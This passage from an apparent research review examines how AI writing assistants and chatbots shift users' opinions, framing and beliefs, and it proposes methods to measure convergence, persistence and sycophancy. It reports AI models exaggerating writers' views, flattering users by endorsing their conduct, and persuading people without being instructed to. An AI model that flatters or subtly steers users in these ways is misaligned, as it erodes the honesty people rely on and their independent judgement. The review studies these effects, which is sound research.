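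Another possible explanation is that the suggestions displace the writer's own ideas. A person who pauses to think of a reason and is shown one instead may never think of her own, and so may remember the assistant's reasons when she takes the survey. Neither warning would help much, because knowing that some arguments were slanted doesn't bring back the ones that never came to mind. Researchers could test this by having half of the writers list their own reasons before the assistant switches on. Naaman told Science News that he does something similar, turning to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Displacement would be the likely explanation if making the list protected writers from the shift in opinion, and could account for little of the shift if it didn't.

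People may also defer to an assistant that seems to know more than they do. In the social media experiment, 66% of those whose views the assistant contradicted still agreed that it was knowledgeable and had expertise. But Jakesch and colleagues saw no sign in these participants' comments that they felt obliged to go along with it. An experiment could measure how much perceived expertise matters by giving all writers identical suggestions, but telling some that they came from an expert and others that they came from a random member of the public.

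None of the experiments so far separates these explanations. Sterling Williams-Ceci, lead author of the Science Advances paper, told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to do so. The comparison with the static list shows only that something about writing with the assistant adds to the effect of its arguments.

### From a slanted assistant to an ordinary one

The researchers deliberately made their assistants one-sided to find out what was possible. Ordinary assistants are less consistently one-sided. Before Sweden's 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models 24,717 writing requests each, covering 107 policy proposals (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*). No model clearly favoured one party. The stance of the text depended on the issue and the kind of text requested, and ChatGPT produced neutral or ambivalent text more often than the others.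 Grok differed most from the rest on topics such as migration, crime and gender.

An ordinary assistant might shift its users' opinions left on one issue and right on another, and a survey that places people on a single left–right scale could miss both changes. Researchers therefore have to measure the model's stance and the users' opinions issue by issue, using the same kind of writing task for both.

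An unmodified assistant is also likely to have smaller effects. In the social media experiment, the assistant's complete sentences supported the intended side at least 80 percentage points more often than the other side. Suppose an unmodified assistant supports one side in 50% of its suggestions, the other in 30% and neither in the rest. Its net slant is 20 points, a quarter as strong. If opinions move in proportion to the slant, which nobody has established, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would become 0.05. The sample-size formula used for a panel gives about 525 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2, and about 8,400 for a shift of 0.05. An experiment with 500 people per group that finds no effect from an unmodified assistant therefore provides very little evidence that none exists.

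Even a shift of 0.05 could matter if the same assistant reaches millions of people, or if repeated use adds to it. But each participant in these experiments used the assistant for one short essay and took the survey soon afterwards, so the experiments measured carry-over lasting minutes, not drift over repeated use. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change in their participants' opinions was probably temporary, but pointed out that real users use the same model repeatedly. Their experiment can't show whether the effects of later sessions add up or whether each session only renews an effect that has faded.

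Surveying people soon after they write also makes it hard to tell whether a change of opinion will last. A person who has just argued against fracking may answer the survey to match, to avoid contradicting herself, and go back to her old answer by the next day. Repeating the survey after a week and after a month, without mentioning the essay, would remove this problem. So would asking people to do something that costs them a little, such as dividing a small real donation between campaigns on opposite sides. Asking unrelated questions between the essay and the survey does not remove it, nor does taking a baseline weeks earlier.

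A longer experiment could have people write with the assistant for several weeks, on a different topic each time. They would also answer questions about topics they never wrote about, to test whether an assistant with a consistent outlook changes those opinions too. However, weeks of slanted help on current political questions would be hard to justify if debriefing doesn't reverse the changes. Using minor questions that few people have considered, such as whether towns should replace traffic lights with roundabouts, would do less harm, though the results might not apply to firmly held views.

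Participants who guess the purpose of a study can also produce a false effect by giving the answers they think the researchers want. This seems unlikely to explain much here. When Jakesch and colleagues asked people what the social media study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Warning people that the assistant was biased made the purpose much easier to guess, but the shift in opinions stayed about the same. It should have grown if people were trying to cooperate, or shrunk if they were trying to prove their independence, although both reactions could have occurred and cancelled out.

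### Text that misstates an unchanged opinion

Slanted assistants changed writers' essays more than their opinions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in the United Kingdom that an assistant can misstate the writer's view even when it tries to express it.

In their main study, 1,501 adults each considered three political proposals from a pool of 100. For each, they rated how much they agreed, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Then Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote another paragraph on the writer's behalf, based on only the rating, only the reasons or only the full paragraph. The researchers asked writers to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

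Participants edited the AI version only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor. In 63% of cases they preferred it to the paragraph they had written themselves. Saving effort was not the reason, since they had already written their own. About half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better.

More than 10,000 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On scales from 0 to 100, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the AI versions than in their own paragraphs, even though those versions included the writers' edits and left out cases where writers preferred their own paragraph. The distortions were largest when the model had only the rating or the list of reasons, but they also occurred when it had the whole paragraph and was told to rewrite it.

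These figures reflect a change in the text. They are not evidence of opinion change, because the study recorded each writer's opinion before the AI wrote anything and didn't test whether it changed afterwards. The team also compared readers' impressions of the writers with how the writers had described themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate.

The same thing could make a population seem to change its mind. Suppose a researcher measures how extreme the posts on a forum are before and after AI assistance becomes common. If assistance adds $D$ points to a post and the share of assisted posts rises by $\Delta s$, then

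$$\text{change in posts} = \text{change in opinions} + \Delta s \times D$$

If the share rises from 0 to 40% and $D$ is 4.5, posts will seem 1.8 points more extreme although no one has changed their mind. The average position might not move, because supporters and opponents seem more extreme in opposite directions. Suppose assistance moves the average for supporters' posts from 70 to 74 on a scale of agreement, and the average for opponents' posts from 30 to 26. The overall average stays at 50, but the gap grows from 40 to 48, and the forum appears to have become polarised.

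A researcher can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the direction of the distortion depends on the task. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports a trial in which people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and heavy use of a model went with nearly 70% more essays that took neither side. The trial had only 100 participants, and the heavy users chose to rely on the model, so some of them may have had no firm opinion to start with. The instructions may also explain the difference from the UK study, where models were always given a stance to express. Someone who hands over the whole question may get an answer that weighs both sides.

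In a second study, Röttger and colleagues warned some of 669 new writers that AI tends to make their opinions seem more extreme, or told them about other distortions. The warnings did not reliably change how often writers edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it. Most people in the main study had said they didn't want to seem more extreme, so they appear to have accepted seeming so in return for clearer and more confident prose.

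Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position made no statistically significant difference either. Having the model write several versions, then automatically selecting one that seemed about as extreme as the writer's own text was likely to be, cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers also preferred the AI version less often, in 49% of cases instead of 59%. A company that chose its model by user preference would therefore have picked the one that exaggerated writers' positions more.

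Text that misstates its writer's opinion can change readers' opinions. In another of the team's studies, 7,996 people rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading a paragraph about them. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further, on a 100-point scale, than paragraphs that people had written alone. The difference was 2.9 points for the paragraphs in which AI had distorted the writer's opinion most, and it was not significant for those with the least distortion. The distorted paragraphs may also have been better argued, so this comparison doesn't prove that exaggeration itself persuades people. Still, researchers who find opinions shifting among people who never use an assistant can't assume that assistants played no part.

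Researchers need a person's private answer as well as the published text to tell whether the person's opinion has changed or the text misstates it. They could ask a sample of a forum's members each year to rate their agreement with a few proposals, with no assistant available, and compare the ratings with the same members' posts. If the posts become more extreme while the ratings stay the same, the members have changed how they write or what they write with, rather than their opinions.

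## Measuring convergence in framing and ideas

Suppose two people write essays in favor of abolishing the death penalty. One argues that capital trials and appeals cost more than life imprisonment, and the other that courts sometimes convict innocent people. A survey would record the same opinion for both, and both essays might contain none of the words that chatbots overuse. But the essays differ in framing, meaning the considerations, examples and causes that a person brings to an issue.

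If the second writer regularly consults a model that tends to discuss cost, she may start to argue from cost too, even if her vocabulary and verdict stay the same. This could matter later, because a person who objects to the cost might accept shorter appeals as a solution, but a person worried about wrongful convictions would not. People do use models when working out what to argue. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), the most common requests were for brainstorming and developing arguments.

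Researchers can measure convergence in framing on the same kind of scale as convergence in vocabulary. Suppose cost is given as a reason in 70% of a model's answers and 30% of people's unaided essays. If the share rises to 40% among regular users but stays at 30% in a comparison group, the users have moved a quarter of the way toward the model. Homogenisation would mean that users' reasons overlap more with one another's.

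### Coding arguments

The most direct method is to count the considerations. Researchers write a codebook that defines each one, and two coders mark which of them each essay contains, without knowing who used a model. Because coders sometimes agree by luck, researchers report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the coders agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose the coders record whether each essay mentions wrongful conviction. They agree on 90% of the essays, but each finds a mention in only 10%. They would agree by chance on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$, so kappa is only 0.44.

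In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared arguments in pairs instead of using a fixed list. A model extracted each essay's main and supporting arguments, then rated how much any two arguments on the same question overlapped. To check the ratings, two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs. They agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.61 when choosing among four degrees of overlap, and 0.80 when deciding only whether the overlap was substantial. Coarser categories are more reliable but can hide a shift between two related arguments.

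An argument is unique if no other argument in its group substantially overlaps with it. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues compared groups at the same sample size. If argument $i$ matches $d_i$ of the others in a group of $n$, its chance of being unique in a random sample of $k$ arguments that includes it is

$$u_i = \binom{n-1-d_i}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{n-1}{k-1}$$

For example, if an argument in a group of nine matches only one of the other eight, it would be unique in half of the samples of five that include it. The group's score is the average of these chances over all its arguments.

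In 195 debates published by the New York Times, 65.3% of the contributors' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the arguments that five models gave on the same questions. The study design probably widened this gap, since editors have reason to invite people who disagree, and each model contributed only one representative argument. Even among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People more often cited a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy, while models referred to what "research indicates". A codebook therefore has to cover supporting arguments and examples as well as the main argument.

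Kim and colleagues also found that 77% of the models' main arguments substantially overlapped with something a contributor had written. A user who makes an argument that a model often makes may well have thought of it herself, so researchers need a comparison group to show that the model made the argument more common. Kim and colleagues compared model-written essays with human ones, so their study included no model users. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most research on diversity in writing has the same limitation.

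Researchers should draw up the codebook from both human and model text. When Kim and colleagues asked models for deliberately varied essays, between 40% and 52% of the main arguments matched nothing that any human contributor had written. A codebook based only on human essays would have no category for these arguments.

### Topic models

Hand coding is slow, so for large collections researchers often use topic models, programs that sort text into themes without a list written in advance. Bhat and colleagues used a version of this method on essays from the experiment on whether social media is good for society. A language model described the themes of individual sentences, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions into 40 clusters. Two researchers then merged and split the clusters to make 20 topics, such as "addiction and distraction", and another language model assigned passages to them.

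The result depends on how broad the topics are. In a study of the death penalty, a topic called "courts" might include both trial costs and wrongful convictions, and the measure would miss a shift from one to the other. Topics also don't show what a writer says about them. In the social media experiment, the favourable and critical assistants both suggested text about friends and family.

### Embeddings that pick up style

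Researchers can use embeddings to measure convergence without defining categories. They calculate the cosine similarity between the embedding of a user's answer and those of model-written answers to the same question. To measure homogenisation, they compare users' answers with each other.

Ordinary embeddings respond mostly to content, but *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) found that style also affects how widely texts on the same topic spread out. Even a slight sensitivity to style matters because the effects being measured are small. Experiments on AI-assisted writing have found increases in similarity of about 0.01 to 0.06, and the rewrites in van Nuenen's study moved stories further than that. Users who had adopted only a model's phrasing might therefore seem to have adopted its ideas.

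*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by having a model extract three to five key points from each essay, then embedding the points instead of the essay. The study analysed short essays by 247 people who had no AI help, one assistant, or two assistants with different roles. The average similarity between people's points was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant, but the difference between one and two was not. The researchers compared the essays with each other and not with a model's own answers, so these figures measure homogenisation. One weakness of the method is that the extracting model may describe different points in the same stock phrases.

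Another approach is to split each embedding into a content part and a style part. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) reports that this doesn't work very well, because the "style" part mostly captures a sentence's grammatical structure. *StyleDistance* (2024) describes how content leaks into embeddings designed to measure style, and reduces the leak by training on examples that express the same content in different styles.

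Estimating the error may be easier than removing it. A researcher could have the model rewrite some human essays in its own style, check by hand that the arguments hadn't changed, and measure how much more similar the essays became to the reference. If similarity rises by 0.05, and users' style has moved a fifth of the way toward the model's, style alone could explain an increase of about 0.01 in the similarity between users' writing and the reference.

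### Suggestions that arrive before the writer's own ideas

Bhat and colleagues studied how an assistant changes what people write about by interviewing 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant. Each person watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking. Many said they had paused to think of a point, seen a suggestion appear, and started considering whether they agreed with it instead. One said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." Another said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions.

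Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing". It can change a person's framing even when they reject the assistant's opinion. Some people disliked a suggestion so much that they wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion determined what they wrote about even though it didn't change their minds.

The logs from the social media experiment fit these accounts. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, probably because they spent time reading and judging suggestions. They also wrote more about the topics their assistant raised. For example, "addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of its users' text.

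People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it, or 1.65 times when the researchers counted only text that people had typed themselves. Neither figure measures only the assistant's influence, because the assistant continued what people had already written and some suggestions therefore followed the writer's choice of topic. Bhat and colleagues say that their work is not strictly causal. Comparing the people randomly assigned to the favourable and critical assistants avoids this problem, and those two groups wrote about different topics.

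This is evidence of convergence toward the assistant's topics. A map of sentence embeddings also suggested some homogenisation, since people who used either assistant covered a narrower range than people who wrote alone. But each assistant argued only one side, which would narrow the range anyway.

### Heavy use, light use and no use

The randomised trial in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* tested a chatbot that had no instructions to take a side. The researchers gave 55 people access to GPT-4o mini while they wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 45 people wrote without it. They classed 28 of the 55 as light users because the model had generated less than 40% of each person's essay, according to the participants' own estimates and the chat transcripts. The other 27 were classed as heavy users.

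Heavy users' essays relied more on statistics and expert opinion than essays written without the model, which more often used personal experience. Light users also cited experts, which people without access rarely did, but light users' essays stayed close to the unaided ones on the map of embeddings. Asking a model for advice may have changed the kind of evidence people used in a way the embeddings didn't capture. The comparison group wasn't allowed to use the internet, so the comparison can't rule out that a search engine would have had the same effect.

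The heavy users chose how much to rely on the model, so comparing all 55 people with all 45 would be fairer, though it would dilute the effect of heavy use. The tight cluster of heavy users' essays shows homogenisation. The map didn't include separate model-written answers, so convergence toward the model is inferred from how much of those essays the model wrote.

The researchers also had three models revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. The students' own revisions moved the essays in various directions on the map, while the models' revisions all moved them in much the same direction. The shifts were large even for the paper's "minimal" edits, but the instruction for those was to rewrite the essay at a similar length. In one of the embeddings, Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted the essays by 0.35 under that instruction and by only 0.04 when told to correct the grammar.

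A small shift can hide a change of argument. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude's grammar edit reversed the reason, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but the essay still concluded that America was not ready.

### Better stories that are more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment that measured both homogenisation and convergence. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence adventure story. Some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, others could request up to five, and the rest had no AI help. The writers could not copy and paste the ideas.

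Readers who didn't know which writers had been offered help rated the stories for novelty and for usefulness, which included how publishable they seemed. Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%. The writers who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most.

To measure homogenisation, Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers had access to one AI-generated idea and by 0.72 points when they had access to up to five. These increases are small, but the scores of stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points.

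The study compared each story with the first idea its writer had received, or with a random idea on the same topic if the writer hadn't seen one. Similarity was 82.9 for people without AI and about four points higher for the other two groups. This shows that writers converged toward the particular plot they saw, not toward GPT-4's habits in general. The score would have risen even if every writer had followed a different plot and the stories had not become more alike.

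They probably did so because a model's ideas resemble one another. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared sets of ideas from models and from people on several measures, including Doshi and Hauser's. The models' ideas were less diverse in all 32 comparisons.

### Moving toward other people's writing

Users' writing can also converge toward that of another group of people. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. About half of each nationality received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

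The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 when neither group had AI suggestions and 0.54 when both did. This difference doesn't show which group's writing changed, so the researchers also compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unaided ones. Suggestions brought Indians' essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unaided essays, and Americans' essays 0.12 standard deviations closer to Indians' unaided essays.

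The study therefore measured homogenisation within and between the two groups, and convergence toward unaided American writing. It did not measure convergence toward GPT-4o, which would require essays written by GPT-4o on the same topics. The p-values are also too low, because the tests treated pairs of essays as independent.

The assistant supplied about 53% of the text in the Indian participants' essays, so much of the change may come from accepted suggestions rather than a new way of writing. To test whether the change went beyond naming fewer Indian foods and festivals, the researchers trained a classifier to predict writers' nationality from the leave-request emails alone. Its accuracy fell from 83% without suggestions to 60% with them, which suggests a change in style.

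The essays about Diwali give more direct evidence on framing. People who wrote alone described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and the particular things their families did, while those with AI suggestions wrote more about gifts, sweets and family gatherings, which someone who knew little about the festival might also choose. Agarwal and colleagues found this difference by reading the essays and chose examples to illustrate it, so coders who don't know which essays had AI help still need to count these details.

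### Testing framing without the assistant

None of these experiments tested people's later unaided writing. Kumar and colleagues included an unaided test, but in a separate experiment on mathematics. The closest evidence is still the study of students who used ChatGPT for creative tasks, which measured only homogenisation.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning ideas, as the picture-guessing game did with synonyms. They could recruit opponents of the death penalty and have an assistant emphasise cost with half of them and wrongful conviction with the other half. A week later, everyone would list, without help, their reasons for opposing it. If 50% of the first group and 30% of the second mentioned cost, the 20-point difference would come from the assistant, apart from sampling error. Both versions of the assistant argue against the death penalty, so a survey of opinions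 alone would probably miss the effect.

The researchers should also ask participants to list their reasons before anyone uses the assistant. Someone who lists three reasons at first and later adds cost has learned an argument, but if she later lists only cost, she may have stopped thinking about her earlier reasons.

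## Measuring belief change from repeated conversation

Most of the experiments on opinion and framing involve a single session. Someone who discusses politics with a chatbot every week might change her opinion a little each time, or she might change it during each conversation and return to her earlier view afterward. To find out which, researchers have to ask her the same questions on several dates, with no model available, and record the model's position on each topic.

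### Asking the same questions again

People rarely give the same answer twice, even when their opinions are stable. Suppose that a woman's opinion of a proposal stays the same, but her rating of it on a scale from 0 to 100 varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 12. The difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of $12\sqrt{2} \approx 17$, so a rise of 10 points is weak evidence that her opinion changed. Averaging three differently worded questions on each occasion would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 10 if their errors were independent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used such an average. As with writing samples, researchers can estimate the noise by taking repeated measurements before anyone uses the model, but these should be several weeks apart so that people don't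 repeat answers they remember.

Noise is most misleading when researchers use a person's first answer to decide how to treat them. Someone who gives an unusually low rating will probably give a higher one next time whatever happens in between, which statisticians call regression to the mean. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of acts such as promoting a relative who performs poorly, then discuss four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 on the nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below 5. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later, while the low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

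Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. If the average rating is 5.5 and 30% of a rating's distance from it is noise, ratings of 7.5 will fall to 6.9 on average without any chatbot. The fall may also look larger after two weeks than after a few minutes, because people asked again within minutes can remember their first rating and repeat it. Each participant also discussed four acts with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The average rating of those acts hardly changed, but high and low ratings could have moved toward the middle and cancelled out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have prevented the problem.

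Using control topics for each person is still a good idea. In a longer study, researchers could ask everyone for their views on 20 topics and randomly choose 10 for each person to discuss with the model. Changes in that person's views on the other 10 would show the effect of the news and of answering the same questions repeatedly. Some of these control topics should be unrelated to any the person discusses, since someone who changes her mind about a carbon tax may also change it about wind farms.

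Researchers also need to measure how strongly people hold a view. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra et al., 2025), 304 people rated factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, excluding 50, before and after reading an AI's response. People switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases. In another 28.7% they already agreed with it and became more certain, and in 9.0% they kept the opposite view but held it less strongly. A yes-or-no question would have missed these last two kinds of change. In a study of opinions, it is better to ask separately how sure people are, because someone can be certain of a moderate position.

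Wu and colleagues found that 19.3% of answers moved away from the AI's side. Some of this movement reflected misunderstanding, since participants misidentified the AI's side in about 10% of cases. When they instead measured movement from the side participants thought the AI had taken, the share fell to 12.2%. Researchers should therefore ask participants what they think the model's view is.

### Movement toward the model's position

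Wu and colleagues calculate how far a belief moved toward the AI's side as

$$\text{shift} = s\,(x_2 - x_1)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the person's ratings before and after, and $s$ is 1 if the AI supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it. This works for a response that plainly takes a side. Ordinary chatbots often take a position nearer the middle, so a researcher should place the model on the same scale as the user by asking it the same questions many times in fresh conversations. If its average answer is $m$, then

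$$\text{movement toward the model} = |x_1 - m| - |x_2 - m|$$

The two formulas can disagree, as they do for two of the topics in this example:

| Topic | Model | User before | User after | Shift toward model's side | Movement toward model's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charges | 70 | 40 | 52 | +12 | +12 |
| Keeping animals in zoos | 45 | 20 | 24 | −4 | +4 |
| Nuclear power | 60 | 80 | 87 | +7 | −7 |

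The user and the model both favour nuclear power, but she started out favouring it more than the model did and has since moved further from its position. She still objects to zoos more than the model does, but has moved closer to its position. Her average movement toward the model is $(12 + 4 - 7)/3 = 3$ points. If she also moved 1 point toward the model on topics they never discussed, the conversations account for the other 2 points.

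When someone's opinion is stable, noise affects both distances in the second formula equally, so the average measured movement is zero. The average is no longer zero if the researcher keeps only the topics on which the person and the model disagreed at first, because some of that disagreement came from noise.

### Learning a bias over hundreds of trials

The clearest evidence that repetition matters comes from simple judgements rather than opinions. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad. Participants judged 150 sets on their own, then 300 more with an algorithm. In these later trials, they answered, saw the algorithm's answer and could then change their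 own. The algorithm was an image classifier trained on the answers of earlier participants, who had called 53% of the sets sad. It exaggerated their bias and called about 65% sad.

The important measure is people's first answer in each trial, given before they saw the algorithm's. Working alone, people called 49.9% of the sets sad. With the algorithm, this rose to 50.7% in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last, about three quarters of the way to the algorithm's rate. Stopping the study after the first block would have missed almost all of this change.

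People who saw another person's answers instead showed no such change, partly because those answers were less biased. The algorithm's bias spread less when Glickman and Sharot told participants that it was a person, reaching 55.3% in the last block. In a similar experiment with moving dots, people thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had changed their judgements by the same amount.

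Participants kept seeing the algorithm's answers between their own, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would have lasted without them. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested this by taking the assistance away. Volunteers looked at images of cells in two colours and had to diagnose an invented disease by deciding which colour was more common. Half of them also saw recommendations from a supposed AI, which were always wrong for samples with a 40/60 colour split and right for the others.

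In the second of three experiments, people with the AI misjudged 35% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. When both groups then worked without it, they misjudged 18% and 5%, so a little under half of the extra errors remained. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when the assistance stopped, although 81% of participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes. People also made the AI's error on evenly split samples, which it had never labelled for them.

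This carry-over was measured within one sitting, on a task people had just learned. They had no earlier opinion to return to and saw dozens of nearly identical cases in a few minutes. Someone who talks to a chatbot about immigration once a month gets far less practice and already has reasons for her view, so these percentages are probably a poor guide to how much her opinion will change.

### How long one conversation's effect lasts

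Persuasion experiments study real opinions and have followed people for longer, though usually after only one or two conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed political issues for an average of nine minutes with models instructed to persuade them. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that a chatbot's arguments against conspiracy theories still had an effect two months later.

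The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Their participants talked to an AI or a human persuader about British policies, or to a chatbot about something unrelated to politics. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversation, 2,782 of them rated the policies again. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 on the 100-point scale, though the remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

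Persuasion therefore seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of the effect survived each month, almost none would remain after ten months, but about a seventh did. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and instructions. OpenAI also tested spoken conversations about hypothetical party preferences, with over 3,800 people in the United States. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an effect of only 0.8% a week later, and gives the immediate effect only as a share of the effect of human conversations.

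None of this shows what happens when the conversations continue. Suppose that one conversation a month moves someone 10 points and that 40% of the accumulated change remains by the next conversation. The remaining change would be 4 points just before the second conversation, 5.6 before the third, and eventually about 6.7 before each one. Regular use would then produce a lasting change smaller than the immediate effect of a single conversation. But later conversations might repeat familiar arguments and add less, or the user might come to trust the model and change her mind more each time. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research, and Wu and colleagues don't test repeated exposure either.

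### Ordinary use over several weeks

The chatbots in these persuasion experiments were instructed to change people's minds. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested spoken conversations and also included a model with no instruction to persuade. That model still shifted opinions compared with a control group, especially among people who had disagreed with it beforehand. An ordinary chatbot can therefore influence opinions without being instructed to, at least right after a conversation.

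No trial seems to have followed people's political or moral views through weeks of ordinary chatbot use yet. The autocomplete experiments used a single writing task, and the Google DeepMind trial lasted five days and concerned closeness, advice and disclosure. *Talk2AI* (2026) is the closest, a dataset of more than 30,000 turns from conversations that the same people had with AI in several waves, with measures of persuasion for each session. Researchers can use it to test whether a later conversation adds to the effect of an earlier one, but the conversations were meant to be persuasive, unlike most everyday chats.

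A trial of ordinary use would have to let people ask whatever they liked and still ensure that they discussed enough of the questionnaire's topics. One solution is to assign each person a few topics to ask about every week, without telling the model to argue for any position. The researchers would repeat the questionnaire at least a month after the last session, since answers given the same evening would mostly reflect the latest conversation.

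### A model that agrees with its user

Chatbots often agree with users without good reason, a tendency called sycophancy. A user who leans toward a view may hold it more strongly if a chatbot tells her every week that she is right. Another user may become surer of the opposite view after talking to the same chatbot. Both users' views would become more extreme without moving toward any position the chatbot holds.

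*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either did or did not endorse their actions. The researchers confirmed that the agreeable version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models. Participants who talked to the agreeable version were less willing to repair the relationship. Each person described a different conflict, so there was no single position for participants to converge toward. The model changed them by presenting a stronger version of the view they already held.

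The average opinion can hide this effect, as it can with exaggerated posts. Suppose supporters of a policy move from 70 to 76 and opponents from 30 to 24. By Wu's formula, everyone would have moved 6 points toward the AI if $s$ came from what the model said in each conversation, but 6 points away if $s$ were a default position of 50.

With enough topics, a regression can estimate both forces:

$$x_2 - x_1 = \beta\,(m - x_1) + \gamma\,(x_1 - 50) + \epsilon$$

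Here $\beta$ is the pull toward the model's position, $\gamma$ is the push toward a more extreme version of the person's own view, and $\epsilon$ is the remaining error. Suppose $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.1 and a user starts at 70. If the model's position is 50, the two effects cancel and the user stays at 70. If it is 90, the user moves up by 4 points. A researcher who chose only topics on which the model's position is neutral could not estimate $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately, so some topics must have a model position that isn't neutral. Noise in $x_1$ distorts both estimates, and the researcher should compare them with the same estimates from people who didn't use the model.

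An experiment can also vary how agreeable the model is. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an agreeing model with a neutral one that presents several perspectives, and in two of its studies adds a third that challenges the user. Without the neutral model, a difference between the other two could be due to either the agreement or the challenge.

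Studies of belief change also need separate measures of confidence and, where there is a right answer, accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a rule while a chatbot gave feedback that either fitted their guess or counted against it. The researchers recorded whether people found the rule and, separately, how sure they were, since agreement might make someone surer of a wrong answer.

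### Lock-in and the diversity of chat logs

Models also learn from their users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model picks up users' beliefs in training and repeats them in its answers, which strengthens the beliefs that the next model learns. A population might eventually settle on one set of beliefs, possibly false, and be unable to abandon it.

They describe the process with a group of $N - 1$ people and one model, all trying to estimate the same quantity. The model gives each person's belief a weight $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the model's answer a weight $\lambda_2$, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. People treat the model's answer as independent evidence although it already contains their own earlier opinions. They therefore count the same evidence repeatedly and become too sure of it. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group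 never settles on the truth if

$$(N - 1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

and does so otherwise. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4, and false beliefs take hold. At 0.05 it is 0.25, and the group reaches the truth. Large groups might seem doomed, but the researchers note that trust in each member tends to shrink as a group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and whatever a language model learns from sources other than its users.

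To look for signs of this in real use, they extracted concepts from the WildChat logs and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts on the branches and broad ones near the root. They then measured how diverse the users' concepts were:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log E\left[\,|T| / |T_{uv}|\,\right]}{\log |T|}$$

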